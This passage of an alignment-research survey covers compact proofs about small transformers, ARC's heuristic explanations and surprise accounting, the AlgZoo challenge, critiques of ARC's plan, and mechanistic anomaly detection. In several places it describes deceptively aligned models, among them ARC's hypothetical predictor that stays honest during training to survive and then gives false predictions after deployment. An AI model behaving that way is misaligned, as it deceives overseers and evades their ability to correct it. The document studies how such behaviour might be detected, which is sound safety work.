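| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Its advantage grows with K. Gross and colleagues repeated the work on 604 more networks, for K = 5, 10 and 20. At K = 20, brute force would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3 did, while the cubic proof established an average accuracy of at least 88.4% in under two minutes.

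### Do shorter proofs contain more understanding?

Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. They measured how much understanding each one used by counting its unexplained dimensions, the free numbers one must still look up after granting the proof's assumptions about structure. Brute force leaves $2^{30}$ unexplained dimensions, because there are 64 output scores for each of $64^4$ sequences. Shorter proofs generally left fewer unexplained dimensions.

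This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities partly measure how many cases the program has to work through. More informatively, Gross and colleagues had also not figured out the inner workings of the component they could not shorten, the one that copies numbers. They had less evidence that short proofs also provide understanding. One proof showed that the direct path hardly depends on the last number, but they acknowledged that the proofs had produced no qualitatively new insight.

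Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful accounts gave tighter bounds. Some networks had score tables that were closer to rank one, so the simplified description fit them more accurately. When the same sub-cubic strategy was applied to all 151 networks, those closer to rank one tended to get tighter bounds without needing longer proofs. In the clearest case, closeness to rank one accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

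One of their techniques shows how a fact about a network can tighten a bound. Suppose the program needs the minimum of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ but cannot afford to check every combination of $x$, $y$ and $z$. Minimising $f$ and $g$ separately is cheap but pessimistic, because $y$ may then take one value in $f$ and another in $g$. If someone knows that $f$ hardly depends on $x$, the program can take the average of $f$ over $x$, written $\bar f(y)$, and move it into the other term:

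$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f(x,y)+g(y,z)] \;\ge\; \min_{y,z}\,[\bar f(y)+g(y,z)] + \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)-\bar f(y)]$$

The last term is now close to zero, so the bound loses little tightness. Without this technique, the sub-cubic proof's bound fell from 70.2% to 34.9% with about the same amount of computation.

Across all the strategies, though, proofs that used more understanding tended to give worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. The proofs that use the most understanding are also the most compressed, and compression loses detail.

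### Errors that might add up

The fall from 67.5% to 31.6% in the table comes from one step taken to save computation. The attention scores are the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the main structure from each matrix, which left small residues that looked like noise. In the network they studied most closely, multiplying out the residues showed that they could change the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. Without that multiplication, the best bound was 97. A cruder method, using only the overall size of each residue, gave 2,732.

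The bounds are so loose because a program that uses only the sizes of the errors has to cover the case where they all reinforce one another. Similarly, if each of 100 coin flips adds or subtracts 1, the total will usually be within about 10 or 20 of zero, but someone who knows only the size of each step can't rule out a total of 100.

Gross and colleagues called this problem compounding structureless noise. They found it among the matrices of a single layer and suspected it would be worse in deeper networks, where worst-case errors can grow at every layer. They also speculated that there is often no short explanation of why the actual errors stay small.

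They tested whether the residues were structureless by replacing the entries with random numbers of similar size. The largest difference then averaged about 1.31, and the real value of 1.85 was about four standard deviations higher. The residues did contain some structure, perhaps because training tolerates larger errors on larger numbers. But that structure makes the error larger than it would be by chance, so it can't explain why the error is so far below 97.

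### Group operations and modular addition

Two later projects applied the method to networks that other researchers had already tried to explain. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks on the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Each network takes two rearrangements and outputs the result of combining them.

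Earlier teams had disagreed about how such networks work. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues thought the networks multiplied matrices representing the rearrangements. Dashiell Stander and colleagues thought the neurons sorted rearrangements into classes called cosets, such as the class of all rearrangements that send a given object to a given place. Wu and colleagues found a structure that accounted for both sets of observations. The neurons work with a set of points, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each rearrangement moves these points only into one another's positions.

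They turned explanations into proofs as follows.

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Find the margin by which the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one.
3. Find a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin exceeds the limit. The real network must be right on all of these.

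A false explanation can make the resulting bound worse but can never push it above the true accuracy. With the new explanation, step 2 needs only one run of the idealised network, because the network's scores depend only on how a candidate answer differs from the right one.

The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. The new one gave at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force, but it gave 0% for about half the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of those networks departed from the explanation, for instance by leaving out some of the pairs of points it requires. This is better evidence than Max-of-K that attempting a proof can teach researchers something. All 100 networks had the properties that the earlier teams reported, so checking for those properties would not have revealed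 the departures.

Stander and colleagues had replaced parts of a network and watched the effect, but those tests would not necessarily have exposed the problem either. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the coset explanation could not fit and got results in the same direction as the original ones.

In the other project, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add numbers on a clock face with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had worked out what went into and came out of the network's main layer of neurons, but not what happened inside it. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in effect computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, so that the neurons together approximate an integral:

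$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, $c$ is a candidate answer, $k$ is one of a few frequencies the network uses, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum.

Yip and colleagues used this account to prove, without running the network on every pair of numbers, that the layer's relative error in approximating the integral was at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency. The actual error was 0.03 to 0.05. A bound below 1 shows that the account captures something about the layer, but it covers only that layer's output and does not prove that the network adds correctly. The rectangles are crowded in some places and sparse in others, which causes errors that partly cancel. The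 bound is loose because the researchers had no efficient way to calculate how much they cancel.

### Guarantees for larger networks

People wrote all these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper proposes building the proof on a sparse crosscoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features shared across several layers.

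Other researchers have kept formal guarantees and given up the attempt to cover every input. Many of them study circuits, small parts of a network that supposedly produce a particular behaviour. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used software for verifying neural networks to find circuits in image-recognition models. If $f_G$ is the whole network and $f_C$ the circuit with everything else held fixed, their software proves that

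$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta$$

for every input $z$ in a region around chosen examples, where $\delta$ is the permitted difference. Circuits that researchers had found by testing samples could fail this condition after even minute changes to the input.

Hadad and colleagues also showed why it is hard to say that a circuit has no unnecessary components. Suppose three components output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, and the circuit combines them by exclusive-or. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, leaving $x_2$. Removing any one component changes the result, so all three look necessary, but removing both copies of $x_1$ together does not change it.

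*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends guarantees of this local kind to attention in pretrained transformers. It proves that what researchers have observed on a single input holds for all sufficiently similar inputs. This helps with small disturbances, but it does not cover inputs quite unlike the ones overseers chose, where a deceptively aligned model might behave differently.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) made a model the size of GPT-2 easier to verify by removing a normalisation step, replacing attention heads with short programs and recalibrating some of the outputs. For closing a quotation mark, a version with only three connections passed. For matching types of bracket, the extracted circuit was exact only if it kept all 144 heads, so it was no simplification. The proofs apply to the altered model within stated limits and do not guarantee anything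 about the original.

Even a method that scaled perfectly would need a formal definition of a right answer. In the compact-proof experiments, arithmetic defines the right answer for every task, but nobody has a formal definition of what it means for a model to report honestly that the diamond is in the vault.

### Where proof and understanding come apart

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) assessed four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science. They found compact proofs promising because the method takes many of those criteria into account. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation proofs, so the assessment is not independent. Judging understanding by compact proofs can overestimate or underestimate it.

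A proof can be short and reasonably tight without giving much insight. Some of the Max-of-K proofs rely on a table of how far the other numbers must be below the largest for the network to answer correctly. Computing this table in the obvious way takes longer than the brute-force proof, but the length of the proof includes only the work of storing and checking the table. A table found by blind search would therefore shorten a proof as much as one that came from insight.

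The simplified attention scores are a subtler example, because the proof relies only on a single pattern dominating the score table. It does not use the fact that the pattern tracks the size of the numbers, though a person explaining the network would mention that first. Gross and colleagues noted that an automated search for compact proofs could not be expected to supply that fact. An overseer who only wants a guarantee may not mind, but the proof then measures how far a person or program has compressed the network's behaviour, which people may still not understand.

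An explanation can also be correct without yielding a short proof. Stander and colleagues had correctly described the neurons in the group-operation networks, but their account gave a bound of 0%. Wu and colleagues concluded that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but that a poor bound is not strong evidence against it. A bound may be poor partly because whoever translated the explanation into a proof made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

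Gross and colleagues take a stricter view and treat poor bounds as a sign of gaps in understanding. That is reasonable when researchers could fill the gap, as they could for half of the group-operation networks. It is much less convincing when the poor bounds come from noise. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short reason why small errors don't accumulate. If they are right, a person could know everything worth knowing about a network and still be unable to write a compact proof of a good bound. They suggested replacing the worst-case assumption about noise with a typical-case one, an approach that ARC was already developing.

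## Heuristic explanations of a network's behaviour

ARC concluded from the compact proofs that proof would not work for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the notion of proof is too strict and proposes heuristic explanations instead. A heuristic explanation is a formal argument that yields an estimate of a network's behaviour. Unlike a valid proof, it is defeasible, which means that further arguments can change the estimate.

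### Why proof asks too much

A proof about a network has to account for every way its parts might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Each interaction the researcher has not worked out adds an error term, and the proof has to assume the worst case for all of them. This is why the bound on the Max-of-K network's error was 97 when the actual error was only 1.85.

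Interpretability researchers rarely prove their explanations. In one image-recognition network, an early neuron that responds to curves feeds a later neuron that also responds to curves. This connection seems to explain the later neuron's behaviour, but a proof would also have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal. In practice, researchers assume that no such neuron exists until someone finds one.

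Mathematicians also use heuristic arguments when they can't prove that a pattern is absent. Most believe that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though nobody has proved it, because the digits show no sign of structure and random digits would be zero a tenth of the time. ARC wants to turn this reasoning into a formal method that a computer can apply to a network.

### The presumption of independence

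Such guesses follow the presumption of independence, the rule that quantities are treated as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Under this rule, the estimated probability that two events $A$ and $B$ both occur is $P(A)\,P(B)$. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the rule in much this form.

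Gabriel Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a Harvard thesis written mostly at ARC, uses the example of twin primes, which are prime numbers that differ by 2. How many pairs are there below 1,000? About one number in $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ is prime. If $n$ and $n+2$ were prime independently of each other, there would be about $1000/6.9^2$ pairs, or 21. Two further arguments change this estimate:

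| Argument added | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|
| None beyond the density of primes | 21 |
| If $n$ is odd, so is $n+2$, which doubles its chance of being prime | 42 |
| If $n$ is not a multiple of 3, $n+2$ is more likely to be one | 31 |

There are actually 35 pairs. No step in the table is a proof, and the second estimate is too high, but each argument brings the estimate closer to 35.

In Wu's other example, counting valid Sudoku grids, the presumption of independence gives estimates that are far too low. A completed grid has to satisfy 27 constraints, one for each row, column and box. Treating them all as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids. Filling in the boxes correctly first, and then treating the rows and columns as independent, gives about 15,000. The true number is about $7 \times 10^{21}$. The constraints are strongly related, and the presumption of independence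 does not show when an important relationship is missing.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a general program, called a heuristic estimator, that would do this for any mathematical quantity. It takes a quantity $Y$ and a list of arguments $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m$, and outputs a best guess, written $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m)$. ARC's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the twenty whole numbers from 101 to 120. Without any arguments, the estimate should be $20 \times 4.5 = 90$. An argument that calculates the digit for 101, which is 5, should raise the estimate to 90.5.

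The estimator should not generalise from examples. Suppose someone runs a yes–no circuit on 100 inputs and gets "yes" every time. The estimator should correct its estimates for those 100 inputs and stay at 50% for all the others, because nobody has given it a reason why one output should resemble another. A statistician would instead conclude that the circuit nearly always outputs "yes". The estimator is therefore a poor way to learn from tests, but a deceptive model could not lower the estimated risk just by behaving well during them.

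Nobody has built a general estimator. Christiano and colleagues left open whether such an estimator could accept every intuitively valid argument without also accepting spurious ones. ARC later proposed that an estimator should be unable to predict the direction of its own errors, but could not formalise this requirement satisfactorily. Until someone solves the problem, a person might mislead an estimator by choosing which arguments to give it. A proof checker does not have this weakness, since no selection of valid proofs can establish something false.

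### Following averages through a layer

For neural networks, researchers can apply the presumption of independence without a general estimator. Take a layer that computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with $z = Ax + b$, where $A$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a list of constants and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the inputs and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and how each pair varies together. The mean and covariance of $z$ follow exactly:

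$$\mathbb{E}[z] = A\mu + b \qquad \mathrm{Cov}[z] = A\Sigma A^{\mathsf T}$$

The next step needs an approximation. If a particular entry of $z$ has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and its values follow a bell curve, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)] = m\,\Phi(m/s) + s\,\varphi(m/s)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(z)^2] = (m^2+s^2)\,\Phi(m/s) + m\,s\,\varphi(m/s)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. These two averages determine the neuron's new mean and variance, which become inputs to the next layer.

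Mean propagation keeps only the mean and variance of each neuron and treats the neurons as independent. It takes very little compute. For a network with eight layers of 256 neurons, *algorithm ideas*, a guide from the machine-learning competition site AIcrowd, gives a figure of about 2.7 million operations, while running the network on a single input takes about a million.

Covariance propagation also tracks how each pair of neurons varies together. For example, let $x$ follow a standard normal distribution, and let two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Each has a variance of about 0.34, so mean propagation gives their sum a variance of 0.68. But the two neurons are never active together, and their sum is the absolute value of $x$, which covariance propagation correctly gives a variance of about 0.36.

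It then introduces another error by treating the sum as a bell curve with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60. About 9% of the values in such a curve are negative, but an absolute value never is. Another ReLU would turn these negative values into zeros and raise the estimated mean to 0.82, although the true mean is still 0.80. Errors like this can accumulate over many layers. Cumulant propagation reduces them by also tracking how larger groups of neurons vary together, but it requires more computation.

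Wu describes the general pattern as alternating between calculating the next layer's distribution exactly and replacing it with a simpler one to keep the calculation manageable. All of the error in the final answer comes from these replacements. In a compact proof, a researcher would have to bound the error each replacement could introduce, but here the researcher only makes a good guess.

### An estimate for Max-of-K

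In early 2024, Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* applied this approach to the kind of network that Gross and colleagues had used for their proofs. Wu's network took ten different numbers between 1 and 64 as input and assigned a probability to each possible answer. Wu aimed to estimate the average probability it assigned to the correct answer.

Wu's method considers each possible largest number in turn.

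1. Use the weights to calculate how the attention scores are distributed. This step is exact apart from rounding, because the method represents each distribution by ten averages, one for each tenth of its values.
2. Convert the scores into attention weights. The weight on the largest number depends on the scores of the other nine, which the method treats as independent.
3. Estimate how each output score is distributed, treating its various contributions as independent.
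4. Convert the output scores into a probability for the correct answer, and average this over all the possible largest numbers.

The calculation took about three seconds and gave an estimate of 0.99992, compared with a true value of 0.99990. It roughly follows the cubic proof, which guaranteed 95.3% accuracy for a similar network that read four numbers. According to ARC, the estimate is much closer to the true value because Wu approximated the error terms that the proof had to bound.

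An estimate close to 100% is not very impressive for a network that is almost always right. Wu therefore made 100 damaged copies by adding random noise to the weights, and compared the estimates with the copies' measured performance. On average the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high. That error is still much smaller than the looser proofs gave on undamaged networks, but ARC has given up the guarantee that a proved lower bound can't exceed the true accuracy. These estimates usually did exceed it, so an overseer who relied on them would have thought the networks more reliable than they were.

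### Surprise accounting

The quality of a proof depends on its length and on the tightness of its bound. For heuristic explanations ARC has a measure called surprise accounting, which puts both considerations into the same unit:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise in the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}$$

Surprise is measured in bits, and one fair coin flip carries one bit. An explanation gains one bit of surprise whenever it relies on something that could equally well have turned out the other way. If the explanation gives an outcome a probability $p$, then $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise remain when the outcome occurs.

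ARC works through a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half that read the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines the two halves. It looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. How surprising this is depends on what someone has noticed about the circuit:

| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
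|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE. The OR of two random values is TRUE three-quarters of the time, so taking the final OR gate into account leaves $256 \log_2(4/3)$ bits of surprise. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125. Finally, the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and the output must be TRUE as well.

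The best explanation in this example is also a proof, but this will not always be true. If a circuit scrambles its inputs the way a cryptographic function does, the best anyone can do may be to treat the output as random.

The third row shows a difficulty with automating this process. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves only slightly more, so this step is almost worthless on its own, but the complete explanation requires it. ARC hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, and that search would have to take steps like this one.

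ARC also uses surprise accounting to define full understanding. Training selects one set of weights from a vast number of possibilities, and the strength of this selection can also be measured in bits. An explanation is complete when its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection. ARC built the example circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it to get the other half, so there was no further structure to find.

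By this standard, an accurate estimate may still fall short of full understanding. Wu had not done the accounting for Max-of-K but strongly suspected that the explanation would exceed its budget.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

People usually try to explain a network in familiar concepts, such as curves or the largest number so far. A heuristic explanation doesn't have to mean anything to a person. It could consist of billions of numbers, as long as a program can turn them into good estimates. ARC sees this as an advantage because a network may work in ways that have no short description in human terms. Like an ordinary interpretability result, a heuristic explanation doesn't have to be certain.

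Under surprise accounting, a lookup table of memorised facts is a good explanation of a network's behaviour if no other explanation has lower total surprise, though people who look for insight may feel that it explains nothing. If the network's answers follow from some simpler rule, the table is a bad explanation.

In Christiano's example of a chess program, overseers could use such an explanation to estimate the program's chance of winning a particular game. The estimate would be lower for games in which the program wasn't trying to win, because the explanation would have to include whatever normally makes trying lead to victory. Overseers would get this lower estimate, but never a statement that the program was "not trying". Christiano expects a similar signal if a model were attempting to take over, with a sudden rise in the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly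 wrong.

Overseers would therefore have to know which question to ask. Someone reading an explanation in ordinary language might discover a problem they had never thought of, but the explanation may also be plausible and wrong. ARC's approach tests whether an explanation's numbers are right instead of relying on people to judge whether it is convincing. This makes failure easy to recognise, even in networks small enough to print on one page.

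### AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and each performs a simple task on a short sequence. ARC has spent most of its effort on a family that finds the position of the second-largest number. These models read a sequence one number at a time and update a small internal state at each step.

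By this time ARC was using the term "mechanistic estimate" for the number a heuristic explanation produces, which is deduced from a network's structure rather than inferred from sampled runs. ARC judges these estimates by surprise accounting and by a more practical test, which compares their average squared error with that of random sampling using the same amount of compute. The practical test is usually easier to pass, and ARC has increasingly concentrated on it.

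| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Full understanding |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full understanding |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial understanding, no adequate estimate |

When the network reads only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's researchers found that the inputs divide into six regions, and that in each one the network compares $a_0 x_0$ with $a_1 x_1$ for some positive constants $a_0$ and $a_1$. In four of the regions, it is enough to know which constant is larger. In the other two, the constants have to be almost equal, and training had matched them to within about one part in 2,048. The researchers used this to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as accurately.

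The surprise totals about 40 bits. Of these, 14 come from checking the signs of all ten parameters and the sizes of four of them, 4 from comparing the constants in the four regions, and about 22 from the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training plausibly did the same amount of selection.

Checking every region this way is infeasible for larger models because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. For the 32-parameter model, the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

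ARC could describe five of the 432-parameter model's 16 neurons fairly well. For instance, one tracks the largest number up to the step before last, and others compute the largest number with one recent entry left out. This is a sensible way to find the second-largest number, and ARC's researchers used the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that was 99% accurate. But most of the trained model's other 11 neurons are more densely connected, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to those in their own design. They also had no good way to handle the errors in their approximate descriptions. ARC said that matching random sampling on most of its larger models would be a major breakthrough, and it challenged readers to do so on the 432-parameter model.

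Several readers tried to explain the network. One found that four of the neurons depend almost linearly on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared, but acknowledged that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards. Another found that the network became 100% accurate when all but the two largest numbers were set to zero. In this reader's account, the internal state moves along a spiral, and its angle represents the position of the second-largest number. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, indicates whether the largest number came earlier or later. When someone asked whether this could become an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights, the reader thought it was getting close. The reader later produced a more detailed analysis, but no estimate.

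In 2026 Christiano said that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone for ARC. A reader replied that a private tool had computed the accuracy from the weights as 0.953019, exactly the value obtained by sampling, and had traced every error to inputs where two numbers of neighbouring rank are very close. The exact match is suspicious because random sampling would need tens of billions of runs to be reliable to six decimal places. The tool may have sorted the errors in one sample by cause instead of predicting the error rate independently.

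These attempts illustrate why ARC distrusts explanations that only have to persuade a reader. The explanation based on leaving out recent numbers and the one based on a spiral both seem to describe something real about the same network, but nobody has used either to calculate how often the network is right. Large language models can easily do the task these networks were trained for, so a method that can't explain a network with 432 parameters is very unlikely to explain a language model in full, although a partial explanation might still be useful.

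### Can anyone find the explanations?

ARC has long recognised that a good explanation might exist but be too hard to find. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called this the natural candidate for its main technical risk, because there was no simple reason to expect finding explanations to be feasible. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but more likely than not that finding them is much harder than finding the phenomena themselves.

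David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its plans. He then wrote a series of posts about the obstacles to those plans, including his objection to the search for explanations. ARC recommended the posts to its readers.

1. Some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. An early language model called GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training data. The reasons why lie in American history, and no search through the weights will find them.
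2. A search for explanations must therefore accept some facts as given. But if it can also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the data, it will explain nothing that matters, because a deceptively aligned model fits that description perfectly.
3. ARC did not plan to draw a sharp line between the two kinds of fact. It planned to score explanations by how much of importance they covered, and to let the search run until it had used up a budget set at some percentage of the cost of training.
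4. The score then has to direct the search towards scheming, and nobody knows how to write such a score. A network may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing about gravity. Explaining both facts by gravity would be better by most standards, but a search that tried to do so could spend its whole budget rediscovering physics the network never learned.
5. If a model schemes only on rare occasions, scheming may contribute nothing to its performance in training. A score based on that performance would give the search no reason to look for it, and the budget could run out first.

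A reliable detector of catastrophes would help with the last two steps, since the search could work backwards from whatever triggered it. ARC often assumed that it had an accurate detector that was too slow to run on every output. Matolcsi replied that ARC had no plan for tracing the detector's signal back through a network.

One defender of the approach pointed out that ordinary training solves a similar problem. Gradient descent finds a good split between facts to memorise and facts to derive from general rules just by reducing the loss, without anyone specifying the split. The search for explanations could do the same if it had a suitable loss of its own. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training devotes a network's capacity to whatever improves its predictions, whereas the search would have to devote capacity to scheming, which does not improve them, without also devoting it to countless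 other things that don't.

Jacob Hilton, who led ARC's research at the time, gave a more modest defence that did not depend on the full plan. He thought the best case for the work was that a formal framework for heuristic arguments, if ARC could develop one and apply it convincingly to neural networks, would probably be useful for something, just as a complete reverse-engineering of networks would be. Matolcsi replied that even this goal required a way to handle facts that come from the data. After discussing it with others, Hilton agreed that Matolcsi was basically right about any realistic use in alignment, because the models that cause concern all learn from real data. Hilton still thought that handling such facts would be easier once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but he now saw value in working on both in parallel.

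Christiano responded in 2026, after returning to ARC, by rejecting the premise that the search requires a choice. ARC now intends to explain everything that happens within a computation, taking only facts about the data as given. In chess, for example, it should be possible to calculate how much losing the queen reduces a program's chance of winning, instead of accepting the queen's value as a fact. The explanation would be about as large as the network and would develop alongside it during training. It could leave out minor details with no structure behind them, because the estimator could work them out by spending more time on a question.

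He also had an answer to the second step. It is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", and it takes up very few of a network's parameters, whereas the fact that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself. A search that prefers simple facts about the data would accept the first fact but not the second, so it would have to explain the good behaviour by how the model works. Matolcsi thanked him for the update but said he was no longer closely enough involved to engage with it.

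This addresses the worry about priorities, because a search that explains all of a network's learned machinery can't leave out the machinery responsible for scheming. It also makes the task much larger, and Christiano acknowledged that the changes moved the difficulty to the earlier steps of the plan. Some of the original problem may also remain. He expects the explanation to answer typical questions about a network, but allows that a very specific question might need extra advice about as long as the question. If the exact circumstances in which a model would defect are that specific, somebody may still have to know where to look for them.

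Matolcsi gave ARC's ambitious plan about a zero chance of success, and said that people at ARC usually gave it 10–20%. *Returning to ARC* puts the chance at about 10%. Christiano adds that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months, because it is now making a specific technical bet.

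## Detecting when a model acts for an unusual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) means flagging an output that looks normal but has an unusual internal cause. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the idea in November 2022 as a way to elicit latent knowledge, and hoped it would also help with deceptive alignment. ARC wanted heuristic explanations partly so that overseers could notice when a model produces a right-looking output for the wrong reason.

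### The usual reason for a diamond on camera

Overseers begin with trusted data. In the vault story, these are cases where the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. The predictor's output in these cases follows a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, the views from different cameras match, and the diamond stays in place between frames. The overseers then look for an explanation of this pattern in the predictor's weights and inputs.

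If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation for why the diamond's image doesn't change might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image still doesn't change, but this explanation no longer applies. The atoms did change, and the image matches only because the robber built the fake to match. The explanation also fails if the robber tampers with the cameras, since the light they record no longer comes from the diamond. The Alignment Research Center thought it might be impossible to steal the diamond while keeping it on camera for the normal reason.

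To state the problem more exactly, let $f$ combine the model with some property of its output, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Let $D$ be the trusted data and $x^*$ a new input. The task is to work out how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]$$

comes from the same causes that make $f$ vary on $D$, and how much from new ones.

Ordinary out-of-distribution detection checks whether the input itself is unusual. A vault painted purple would be an unusual input, but the predictor might process it in the usual way. But given an ordinary-looking plan, the predictor might forecast a diamond on camera for a reason that never applied in the trusted data.

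ARC's example of deceptive alignment is a video predictor whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. During training it predicts honestly because it has concluded that its survival depends on doing so. After deployment it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the network, but the reason its outputs vary changes. In training they vary with its beliefs about the videos, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. After deployment they vary with its strategy. If a detector could identify this change, overseers could shut the model down and retrain it on the input that triggered the detector. ARC acknowledged that this might not be enough if even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

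### Testing an output by leaving reasons out

A large network probably predicts a diamond for many reasons, and the trusted data may include a few undetected instances of tampering. ARC therefore proposed a procedure that doesn't require anyone to know which reasons are bad.

1. Explain the behaviour on the trusted data as a collection of separate reasons.
2. Choose a small number $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the share of trusted cases that bad reasons could account for.
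3. Consider every set of reasons $S$ that still explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the behaviour on the trusted data. Any of these might be the complete set of good reasons.
4. Given a new output, look for a set $S$ that fails to explain it. If there is one, flag the output.

If only one of the $N$ reasons can apply at a time, and reason $k$ has probability $p_k$, the condition in step 3 is

$$\sum_{k\in S} p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k$$

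Suppose no thief came in 90% of the trusted cases, a lock stopped the thief in 9.99%, and a camera fault mimicked tampering in 0.01%. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1%, the overseers can leave out the tampering but neither of the other reasons, so they will flag a new output that depends on tampering and accept one that depends on the lock.

The procedure only works if there are limited ways to divide up an explanation. If overseers could leave out any individual cases, they could always leave out something that the new output depended on, and they would flag every output. The procedure also needs an explanation to start from, which nobody can yet produce for a large network.

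Some mechanisms may be hard to tell apart even in principle. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives the example of the Fermat test for whether a number $n$ is prime. The test checks, for randomly chosen values of $a$ smaller than $n$, whether $a^n$ leaves the same remainder as $a$ when divided by $n$. Primes always pass, and most other numbers soon fail. But Carmichael numbers, such as 561, pass for every $a$ although they aren't prime. Someone who knew only this test couldn't recognise that 561 had passed for a different reason. ARC used the example to consider what it would be like to be unable to recognise tampering.

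### New situations

In the example above, suppose a lock had stopped a thief in only 0.05% of the trusted cases. The overseers could then leave out the lock as well as the tampering, and they would flag every case in which the lock stopped a thief. ARC saw from the start that a detector might flag a creative new defence as readily as a faked video. One reader commented that wanting to do things for unusual reasons was the typical important case.

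ARC replied that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be very useful, and might find plans that no human could understand, as long as the diamond stayed on camera for the usual reason. It also said that for deceptive alignment, it might be acceptable to flag new situations and have people examine them. ELK is more demanding because it requires a correct answer in the new situation.

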